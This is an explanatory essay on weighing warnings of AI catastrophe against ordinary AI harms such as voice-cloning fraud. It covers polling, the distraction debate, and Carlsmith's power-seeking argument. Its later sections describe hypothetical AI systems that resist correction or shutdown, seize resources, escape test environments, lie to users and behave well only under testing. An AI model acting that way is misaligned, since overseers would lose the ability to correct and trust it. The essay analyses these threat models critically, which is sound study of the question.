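# How to weigh warnings of AI catastrophe against ordinary AI risks

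## The two kinds of AI risk and the judgement to be made

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people otherwise do by thinking, such as translating a text, writing a program or assessing a loan application. Some experts warn of an extreme scenario, in which AI kills a large share of humanity or permanently ends human control of humanity's future. Others point to ordinary risks, which are harms that AI already causes and that could in principle be counted, such as fraud, crashes and biased decisions. A citizen, journalist or legislator who hears both claims has to decide how much to believe each one and what to do about it.

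Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, described two narratives that often compete in public debate. The risks need not exclude each other, so nobody has to pick a side at the outset. Some dangers fall between the two definitions. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid, for example, might kill thousands of people without destroying civilisation. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* calls events of this size "crisis risks".

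### A one-sentence warning and a telephone call

The best-known short version of the extreme warning is the *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It is a single sentence, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that priority with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three companies that build leading AI systems. No leader from Meta had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

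The sentence is about priority and gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would come about, so a person who put the chance at one in a thousand and a person who put it at one in two could both have signed in good faith. The Center kept it short on purpose, explaining in the preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a list of names would show how many others shared the worry. The press release headline went further than the signatories had and put the risk itself "on scale with nuclear war". The Statement is evidence only that the signatories agreed the danger deserves serious effort.

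They were also worried about machines that did not yet exist. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said at the time that nobody was claiming ChatGPT posed such a threat (Cheddar, *artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction experts warn*).

One ordinary AI harm is fraud using voice-cloning software, which imitates a real person's speech. A woman might hear her grandson's voice on the phone saying he has had an accident and needs money now, so she wires it. Victims of these "distress scams" lost more than $5 million in 2025, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*. That is a small part of the losses from all AI-related scams, which the FBI's internet crime report totaled for the first time that year. It counted 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The FBI cautioned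 that the true figures could be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

### Five terms and a smoke detector

A household smoke detector is enough to introduce the vocabulary for weighing both claims. Suppose one goes off at three in the morning. (The figures below are illustrative.)

The woman in bed has some *credence* that the house is on fire, which is a degree of belief she could write as a probability. To set it, she can start from the *base rate*, which is how often similar alarms turned out to be fires. If one of 50 alarms in homes like hers was a fire, the base rate is 2%. She then adjusts for what else she knows. A smell of burning plastic should raise her credence well above 2%, and remembering that her son makes toast at night should bring it below 2%. The base rate also depends on which alarms she counts as similar.

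*Expected loss* is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Risk analysts began using "risk" in this sense in a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety, and it is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). If her credence that there is a fire is 2%, and a fire she slept through would destroy $200,000 of property, the expected loss from staying in bed is $4,000.

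She can go wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* is a warning that she believes or acts on when there is no danger. A *miss* is a real danger that she does not believe in or does not act on. Put the cost of getting up to check at $10 of lost sleep, and assume that checking always saves the house:

| | Fire | No fire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She gets up | Correct response: $10 | False alarm: $10 |
| She stays in bed | Miss: $200,000 | Nothing lost |

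Over 50 such nights, getting up every time costs $500, and staying in bed every time costs $200,000. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018), a paper in evolutionary medicine, shows that a response is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is greater than the loss from responding divided by the loss from the danger. For the woman in bed, that threshold is $10 divided by $200,000, or 1 in 20,000, and her 2% is far above it. In the paper's example, someone hears a noise that might be a lion. If running away uses 100 calories and an attack is equivalent to losing 10,000, running is worthwhile at any probability above 1%. At that threshold, 99 in 100 flights are false alarms, and the policy is still correct. So a long record of false alarms does not, on its own, show that the alarm was badly set.

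Nesse, however, confined the principle to cases where the response has only minor drawbacks and the possible loss is large. The simple formula also assumes that the response gives complete protection. IFSEC Global warned that after too many false alarms, some businesses disconnect their detectors and staff grow complacent. A false alarm today can therefore help to cause a missed fire later.

No alarm setting eliminates both false alarms and misses. A smoke detector sounds when the particles in the air pass a certain level (NIST, *How Do Smoke Detectors Work?*). Lowering that level catches more fires but also causes more false alarms from things like burnt toast. Better information helps. Nesse points out that when signs of danger are easier to separate from background noise, false alarms can fall without any loss of safety. In the AI debate, the counterpart would be evidence that distinguishes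 a dangerous system from a harmless one. People also have trouble keeping the two errors apart. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which subjects partly failed to distinguish the rate of false alarms from the rate of misses.

### Why the two are hard to compare

These terms mostly work for the cloned voice. Past cases provide a rough base rate, and the loss has limits. KTVU reported that victims lost nearly $21 billion to cyber-enabled crime of every kind in 2025. Even if AI had played a part in all of it, the loss in the FBI's figures could be no more than about 23 times the $893 million. Unreported fraud would raise both numbers. A legislator can still work with a margin of error this wide.

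The extreme scenario has no past cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that engineers can treat the failure rate of a technical component as known when it has a long record of use, but experts' guesses about how often a new type of component will fail need constant revision. A warning about human extinction is an extreme case of the second kind of estimate.

The empty record is not a reason for comfort. *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes* (Pigliucci and Boudry, 2013) explains that missing evidence counts against a claim only when the claim, if true, should have produced that evidence by now. Nobody would be around to record a past human extinction, and the Statement concerned systems that nobody had built. Because the Statement doesn't describe a mechanism, it is even harder to know which early signs a sceptic should expect to see.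 A more detailed warning can be held to a stricter standard because it implies particular signs that should appear before the catastrophe.

The world has about eight billion people, so a credence of one in a thousand that AI will kill them all gives an expected loss of eight million lives, which is on the scale of a world war. A credence of one in a million gives 8,000, which is on the scale of one severe earthquake. Because the possible loss is so large, disagreements about the credence become large disagreements about the expected loss, and no count of past cases can settle which credence is nearer the truth. Fraud is a known problem of uncertain size, whereas it is uncertain whether the risk of AI catastrophe exists at all.

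Ordinary risks also allow people to learn from failure. Before car makers introduced air bags on a large scale around 1990, engineers tested them in simulated crashes with dummies of many body weights. The bags still injured a considerable number of people, most of them slightly. Engineers then studied the accidents and made such injuries rarer and milder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to show why products need watching after they go on sale. Banks and police can learn from cases of voice cloning in much the same way. An extreme scenario, by definition, leaves little or no chance to correct the design.

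### What healthy scepticism asks

Healthy scepticism means asking the same questions about every claim about AI risk, whether alarming or reassuring. What would cause the harm, or prevent it? What is the evidence? If the claim is wrong, what would the consequences be, and for whom?

The cloned voice does well on all of them. The Statement does badly on the first, the mechanism, and its only evidence is its signatures. These count for something because many of the signatories know the field, but they are testimony. Later warners have also had trouble describing a mechanism. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers he saw. When pressed to say how AI would end humanity, he suggested a synthetic virus or a series of hacks against infrastructure. GZERO Media found this vague but still wanted regulation, which is a coherent position.

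Reassurances need the same scrutiny as warnings. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) argued for prudence over panic, partly because experts have reached no consensus that extinction is likely. The lack of consensus is a good reason not to be certain of doom, but it doesn't justify certainty about safety, because experts haven't agreed on that either. The editorial also cites technical analyses that find extinction threats implausible. A sceptic would ask which analyses these are and how much they allow for their own error. To its credit, the editorial also held that people should take even unlikely risks seriously.

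Pigliucci and Boudry separate two burdens of proof that people often confuse. The burden of proof for belief falls on whoever contradicts well-supported background knowledge, which can mean the person who denies something. Where experts have no settled view, it arguably falls on whoever makes the new claim, which for AI extinction suggests the people giving the warning. The burden for action depends on which error would do more harm. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, borrowed an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room admits many healthy people with chest pain to avoid sending home one person having a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price compared the extinction warning to the emergency room case. The worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it,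 so on his view the heavier burden falls on those who want to set the warning aside.

These two burdens favor opposite conclusions, and much of the public quarrel comes from treating them as one when they apply to different questions. A toxicologist's results on a new chemical may be too inconclusive for a textbook but strong enough to justify limits on its use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction between what science should accept and what policy may act on. A legislator can therefore consistently vote for a modest precaution while thinking that extinction from AI is unproven, or even improbable.

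People who dismiss the warnings skip this work. Price mainly criticised a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which called talk of existential risk "fearmongering" and urged readers to attend to present harms instead. He objected that the journal had nothing like the expertise to rule out the danger with the confidence that such stakes demand. His objection seems right, but his principle only helps us decide when a danger deserves attention, not which measures are worth their drawbacks. Banning a useful technology calls for stronger grounds than asking a company to report its safety tests.

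Doubt does not justify suspending all action. Waiting for proof is itself a policy that may miss a real danger, and Price argues that doing nothing is simply one option among others. The opposite mistake is to act on every disaster that somebody can imagine. Pigliucci and Boudry warn that precaution can paralyse public policy when people stop asking how plausible the danger is. Price accepts that, without a check on plausibility, a claim of large enough harm could rule out almost anything. He answers that the probabilities experts give for AI disaster are far from tiny, so his argument depends on how reliable those estimates are.

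The judgement is easier to make in stages. A reader can start with what the public believes and whether talk of doom draws attention away from present harms. The next stage is to break the warning into steps that evidence can test, and then to consider the experts on both sides and the probabilities they give. Past warnings show how often alarm and reassurance have each been wrong. The reader can then decide how much a small chance of catastrophe should count, measure the ordinary risks, and look for oversight that makes sense whichever side is right.

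## What the public believes, and whether talk of doom distracts from present harms

Between August 2025 and October 2026, pollsters who asked Americans about AI and human extinction got results ranging from 16% to 73%. Opinion moved during that time, but most of the spread comes from differences in the questions, since polls taken or published within a single month, from mid-September to mid-October 2026, ranged from 33% to 73%. To interpret one of these figures, a reader needs to know the date, the wording, the answers offered, and whether the pollster asked about worry, likelihood or priority.

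### How to read a poll on AI doom

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reported the highest figure, with 73% of American adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That wording is easy to agree with, because even someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand can accept that AI "could potentially" do it. "Concerned" also mixes how likely people think an outcome is with how bad it would be. A parent can be very concerned about meningitis while knowing that her child will almost certainly never catch it. The 38% figure for "very concerned" is a better guide to strong feeling than the 73%, but neither shows how likely people think the threat is.

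Pollsters can measure worry about AI separately from how likely people think extinction is. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, polled 2,444 US adults in April 2023, with one question about worry and another about the risk of extinction within 10 and 50 years.

A poll's answer scale affects its results as much as the question does. In an online poll for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, the London firm Public First asked 2,064 US adults how great a risk advanced AI poses of destroying humanity. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain", 20% said the risk was significant and 26% said it was moderate. The majority in the headline is the sum of these three groups, 63%, which Anadolu rounded up to "about two-thirds". An editor could have used the same answers to report that 37% see a significant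 risk or worse, or that 17% are almost certain of doom.

So the majority depends on people who answered "moderate", which The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) described as the most common answer among both Trump and Harris voters. "Moderate" has no agreed size, so one respondent may mean 1% and another 30%. It is also an easy choice for someone with no firm view. The poll's margin of error was 2.2 points, far smaller than the 26 points that depend on whether "moderate" counts as alarm.

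The numbers are lower when surveys ask about likelihood. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). In October, 33% of adults saw a "high risk" of extinction from the growth of AI (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026).

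The lowest figure comes from a question that limited how many dangers people could choose. For YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 adult citizens picked up to three causes of human extinction that they thought most likely. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). Robots or AI got 16%, about the same as volcanoes and tsunamis. Someone who thought AI quite likely to kill everyone could still have left it out if they thought three other dangers were more likely.

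| Poll | When | What counted as a "yes" | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac University | Released 30 September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico/Public First, in Anadolu Agency | 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| ABC News | 9–13 October 2026 | High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |
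| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | Likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov | 14–16 August 2025 | AI among up to three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% |

YouGov drew its respondents from volunteers on its panel and weighted them to resemble the country. The October poll used a probability-based panel, whose members the pollster selects at random, and had 2,545 respondents, according to the full text of the ABC report in The Pulse of NH. A badly worded question can distort the results of either method.

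The date matters because concern about AI follows the news. Public First ran its poll just as current and former Anthropic employees were making headlines by warning that AI could kill everyone. Some of that week's alarm may fade, as it has before. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, 46% of the 20,810 US adults YouGov surveyed were very or somewhat concerned about AI causing the end of the human race. By late 2024 the figure was 36% in a much smaller YouGov survey, according to MarketingProfs, even though the technology had kept improving. Concern rose again in YouGov's surveys after March 2025.

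### What Americans believe in 2026

Outright disbelief is now a minority view in US polls. Only 25% of Quinnipiac's respondents were unconcerned about AI threatening human survival, and 11% were "not concerned at all". In the Politico poll, at most 37% put the risk below moderate, including people with no opinion. By May 2023, 61% of Americans already believed AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023).

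However, believing there is a risk of disaster is very different from expecting one. In polls that asked for something close to a prediction, between a quarter and a third of Americans said that extinction was likely or the risk was high. It is therefore wrong to call the fear fringe or to claim that most people expect doom. We can't tell from these polls how dangerous AI is, since few respondents have studied the question.

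Opinion is also more evenly divided when the question doesn't name AI. When YouGov asked early in 2026 about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, 41% were concerned and 45% were not, though only 19% were "not at all concerned". People who had worked in the technology industry were split similarly, with 43% concerned and 51% not.

People who fear extinction from AI may be worried about humans misusing it rather than machines rebelling. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people misusing them. A respondent who ticks "high risk" may therefore be picturing a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, a danger that needs different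 evidence and precautions from a system that escapes its makers' control.

Ordinary AI risks worry more people than extinction does. In the October ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. The poll also found that 62% feared people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI and 54% feared greater economic inequality, compared with 33% for extinction. In Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, corrupt government officials ranked first, as usual, while AI "harming the political process" ranked third and AI "hurting the economy" seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026).

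General unease has grown as well. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that about half or more of every age group were more concerned than excited about AI. The overall share was 52%, up from 37% in 2021, as Tangermann (2026) reported in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, and 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had become less favorable after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults. None of this is evidence that people expect AI to cause human extinction. Lange and Rozen (2026), in *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, reported that 73% of Americans were worried about increased use of AI. Quinnipiac's figure for human survival and ABC's for hacking were also 73%, so the three are easy to confuse.

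The mood in Britain looks similar, at least on broad questions. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April and found that 41% were afraid of AI, 48% would rather avoid it and only 24% thought it positive for humanity. Still, 43% agreed that they would use it in future, while 26% disagreed. These questions measure fear and dislike of AI, so the 41% is not an estimate of how many Britons believe it will cause extinction.

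The political divide over AI risk has changed more than the overall level of concern. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The Politico poll found a smaller gap, with 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters seeing at least a moderate risk. If the gap widens, answers may come to reflect party loyalty as much as views about AI, making the polls harder to interpret.

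### Where scepticism remains

In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies, 21% had some and 3% had a lot. Yet about half of the Politico sample thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. People can think these leaders are sincere and still not trust them to run a dangerous project. Distrust also doesn't settle whether to discount the leaders' warnings that their products might kill people or their assurances that their companies have the danger under control.

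Confidence in politicians is not much higher. When asked which party they trust to handle AI, 49% of the ABC sample said neither. In May, CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reported widespread doubt that government policy would keep AI use appropriate. Still, Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

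How far people would go to restrain AI development depends on the options a poll gives them. The Politico poll offered a choice between pausing development because AI is already "good enough" and continuing for the benefits, and 48% chose the pause against 31%. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many of those who choose a pause would probably choose a slowdown if they could. A legislator who cites the 48% as a mandate for a moratorium is relying on a question that had no middle option.

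The deepest scepticism shows in how few people make AI a priority. In the poll that Jain reported, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but just 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which leaves only about 2%, some 60 people in a sample of 3,008, who did both. Most of the 6% who ranked AI highly must therefore have had other reasons.

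It would be odd for someone who sincerely expects human extinction to rank it below grocery prices. One explanation is that respondents may call extinction "likely" to express dislike of AI, or of the people who sell it, without believing it strongly enough to change anything they do. Jain offered another, that the danger stays theoretical until voters see the effects in their own lives. He compared it with abortion. Polls had long shown that ending Roe v. Wade was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with him, worried that only a crisis would make AI matter to voters in the same way.

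These explanations lead to different forecasts. If respondents don't feel strongly about their answers, the majority in the polls will disappear once regulation has a serious downside. If the fear is real but dormant, one bad event could produce a sudden demand for drastic laws. Jain's data can't show which explanation is right, and he said that anybody who claims to know the political implications is lying.

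It is also unclear whether people worry less about AI as they become familiar with it. The Chapman survey found that heavy users worry less, but David Brancaccio of Marketplace couldn't tell whether using AI builds trust or optimists use it more. In the late-2024 YouGov survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were worried about the end of humanity, compared with 36% of respondents overall. These findings can both be right, because using a chatbot daily is different from believing oneself well informed. Together they weaken the assumption, common on both sides of the debate, that the other side just needs to learn more.

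### The case that doom talk distracts

Some critics of the extinction warnings think the warnings do harm. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* was titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The same year, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* that people should focus on the real harm AI causes rather than "end-of-humanity hype". Hoes and Gilardi summarise the critics' position as holding that present problems such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography are more urgent than speculative ones. The critics say that talk of what future systems might do distracts from harms they can already demonstrate and serves the interests of technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi trace the worry to a 2016 article in *Nature* by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, and to a concern that misguided fears about AI could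 divert resources.

This *distraction hypothesis* is a claim about cause and effect. Warnings of extreme danger from AI could crowd out other concerns whether or not they are true. Price's reply to the editorial is about whether *Nature* was entitled to dismiss the danger, so it doesn't address the hypothesis. Testing the hypothesis requires comparing concern about present harms with and without the talk of doom.

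### What Hoes and Gilardi tested

Hoes and Gilardi ran such a test three times in 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Everyone then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits.

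In the first study, in February, the researchers asked 3,000 Americans how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. They realised that this question might mix likelihood with severity (the same problem as with "concerned" in the polls), so in May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons how likely each outcome was within ten years and, separately, how significant it would be if it happened. In June they put all three questions to 4,800 Americans.

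In that last and largest study, participants rated immediate risks well above existential ones, both for AI's capability to cause them and for their likelihood, even when they had just read the doom headlines. They rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about the same, which is strange if they took "existential" literally, because the end of humanity would be worse than any amount of bias in hiring. Perhaps a scale that stops at 10 left them no room to show the difference. Either way, the impact ratings look like the least trustworthy of the three.

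The doom headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate risks also rose in the first study, by 0.18 points, though they should have fallen if people had a fixed amount of attention to divide among risks. A possible reason is that frightening news about AI makes people warier of AI in general. The rise was smaller in the third study (0.12 points) and no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

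That correction matters for the one result that supports the critics. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies. Even if the headlines had no effect, 69 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four "significant" findings by luck, so the researchers adjusted their P-values. (A P-value is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real effect.) In the second study, people who read the doom headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjustment raised the P-value for this result from close to zero to 0.051, just above the 0.05 threshold.

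Neither a p-value of 0.051 nor one of 0.049 settles whether there was an effect. The third study provides better evidence. It repeated the comparison and found a rise of 0.11 points, which chance could easily explain. The second study also found a tendency in the opposite direction on likelihood. Doom headlines raised ratings of how likely immediate risks are by 0.36 points, but that result was also not significant after the correction. Together, the studies make a large distraction effect on opinion improbable, though a small effect on how serious people think present harms are remains possible.

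The polls fit this picture. After weeks of alarming coverage in September 2026, Americans still put hacking and job losses far ahead of extinction. In the October poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction (40% to 24%), but also of growing inequality (66% to 36%) and of people losing the ability to decide for themselves (68% to 55%). This is only a correlation, and general hostility to AI or to the Trump administration's handling of it might explain both sets of worries. But if fear of extinction made people worry less about present harms, we would expect the opposite pattern.

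### Opinion is not a budget

The experiment doesn't rule out the distraction that critics describe. Hoes and Gilardi gave people extra reading about doom without taking anything away, but newspapers have limited front-page space, legislative committees have limited hearing days, and foundations have limited grant money. Talk of extinction could displace other issues in all of these places without changing what the public worries about. Five headlines on one occasion are also much less exposure than several years of coverage.

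To test whether talk of doom distracts legislatures and funders from present harms, a researcher would have to measure more than opinions. They could count the hearings a legislature held on AI-assisted fraud or biased lending before and after the extinction warnings of May 2023. They could also check whether funders of research on algorithmic bias cut their grants, or whether new donors paid for the work on extreme scenarios. Because interest in every aspect of AI rose after ChatGPT, they would also need a comparison, such as a country where the warnings got little coverage. Neither the Hoes and Gilardi experiments nor the opinion polls provide one.

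The limited evidence on whether talk of doom distracts institutions from present harms is anecdotal and mixed. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. His staff might otherwise have drafted a bill on voice cloning, or might have left AI alone. But ABC News described lawmakers weighing action on AI after the warnings from technology leaders, which suggests that alarm can increase the total attention AI gets. The FBI's first total for AI-related scams covered 2025, two years after the extinction statement, so at least one agency was paying more attention to a present harm while talk of doom was growing.

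So far, the evidence mostly goes against the idea that talk of AI catastrophe distracts the public from present harms, but whether it diverts money and time from them remains an open question. Legislators are better placed than most to check, since a committee's calendar will show whether a hearing on extinction replaced one on fraud or was added to it.

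## Breaking a warning into steps that evidence can test

A warning of AI catastrophe needs checking whether or not it distracts from present harms. Like the 2023 Statement, "AI could kill us all" includes no probability, date or mechanism, so nobody can check it as it stands. A journalist who wants a testable claim can ask for an outcome, a date, a mechanism and the signs that should appear beforehand.

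### From a slogan to a claim

A testable version might read, "By 2070, AI systems will have permanently taken power from humanity because they pursue goals their makers did not intend. Before that, weaker systems will lie to their users, break out of test environments and take resources without permission." Carlsmith (2021) examined a similar claim in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to be alive then.

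The outcome in this version is loss of control, which can happen without anyone dying. This is a broader claim than extinction, so a speaker who switches between the two should say which one she means.

The mechanism a warning describes also matters. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) separates accidents and misuse from AI that pursues its own goals against human interests. Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA would make it harder for terrorists to produce an AI-designed virus, but would provide little evidence about whether AI systems have dangerous goals.

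The argument for loss of control has four steps:

- **Capability:** companies build AI systems that outdo humans at work that brings power, such as science, strategy or hacking.
- **Goals:** the systems pursue goals their makers did not intend.
- **Safeguards:** testing, monitoring and shutdown fail to stop them.
- **Reversal:** nobody can undo the harm.

"Pursue goals" here describes behaviour, as when a chess program pursues checkmate, and doesn't imply feelings. Swoboda and colleagues illustrate the goals step with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. A badly specified goal becomes dangerous because a system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and has more money and computing power. The system would therefore have a reason to resist correction even if its goal sounded harmless. Carlsmith contrasts such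 a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith split the argument into six premises and gave each a credence on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Step | Credence | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People can affordably build highly capable systems that plan and understand power | Capability | 65% | 65% |
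| They have strong incentives to do so | Capability | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to use | Goals | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | Safeguards | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Reversal | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | Reversal | 95% | 5.1% |

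He gave the goals step 40% because he was unsure about it. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any conditions, but perhaps not so hard to build one that behaves well in the conditions it actually meets. He also noted that a trillion dollars of damage equals about six Hurricane Katrinas' worth, which is far from the end of human control.

In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. His notes on the change give only the new total, so readers can't tell which steps he revised. When he tried low and high figures for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also had general doubts, because specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

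The argument's structure has lasted better than its probability estimate. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restated the premises as separate claims and added a precondition, that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can now test for this awareness. It matters because a system that recognises a test could behave well only during the test.

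### How a chain of steps misleads in both directions

If a warning depends on six steps, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance that all six happen is 26%. At 50% each, it is 1.6%. Each detail added to a story can only make it less likely, though people tend to find a vivid story more believable. Suppose a warning describes an AI agent that hides, earns money, hires a chemist and releases a virus. If each of those four steps has a 50% chance given the ones before, the whole story has a 6% chance.

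The opposite error is to multiply the chances of steps as if the steps were unrelated. Suppose a warning has six steps, and the chance of each depends only on whether AI turns out to be hard to control, which is as likely as not. Each step has a 95% chance if AI is hard to control and a 65% chance if it is easy. The average chance for each step is then 80%, and multiplying the six averages gives 26%. The correct chance that all six happen is 41%, the average of 74% (0.95 to the sixth power) and 8% (0.65 to the sixth power).

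Carlsmith tried to avoid this error by estimating the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. He conceded that this assumption is hard to imagine properly, and that people's reluctance to give any premise a very high probability lowers the total further with each premise added. A single chain also leaves out other routes to catastrophe. If misuse posed another, independent 5% risk, the combined risk would be almost 10%.

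*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to the framing. Carlsmith asked what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, rather than what must go right for humanity to become safe. This choice can greatly change the risk estimate. If safety requires six things to go right and each has an 80% chance, the chance of safety is 26% and the risk is 74%. Carlsmith defended splitting the argument up in a reply to a different critic in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, where he pointed out that leaving a claim whole can hide how much it requires.

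Both points are right, so it makes sense to calculate the probability in several ways and distrust an answer that changes a lot. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%), which also came to about 5%. But by then he was used to thinking with his original six, and he doubted that the check did much to remove the bias.

### Capability: whether AI will spread like electricity

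The best-known case against expecting such a catastrophe is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in 2025 with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity as a "normal" technology, so they expect AI to have large effects, but over decades. A new AI method changes little until someone turns it into a product and organisations rearrange their work around it. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Where errors could cause serious harm, caution slows adoption further. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

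The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users, not the most careful, set the pace of adoption. It cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement. This rebuttal is weaker than it seems because Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish how many people use AI from how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The wider economy also looked ordinary in May 2026, when *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) noted average growth and unemployment below 5%.

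The reply is stronger when applied to the AI companies themselves. They don't need a hospital's approval to use their own models for AI research, and the AI Futures Project expects this to start a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation of AI research to increase gradually. The Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but argues that continuous progress can still be dangerously fast. The disagreement is about the speed of research inside a few companies, and hospital adoption and GDP are poor guides to that.

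The two sides also disagree about whether human ability is near a natural limit. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting may be close to its limit, but sees no reason why the limit should be exactly the best human performance so far. These predictions are useful because evidence could prove them wrong. The wording of the persuasion prediction matters, though, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't think an experiment shows much about dangerous persuasion if it only changes what people say they believe, or gets them to give a small bonus to charity.

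They do accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. Their main hope is to stop capable systems from gaining power, so most of the dispute is about the later steps.

### Goals: whether bad goals would show up early

Narayanan and Kapoor think a system with badly wrong goals would fail long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, and developers have advantages in solving it, such as access to a system's internals.

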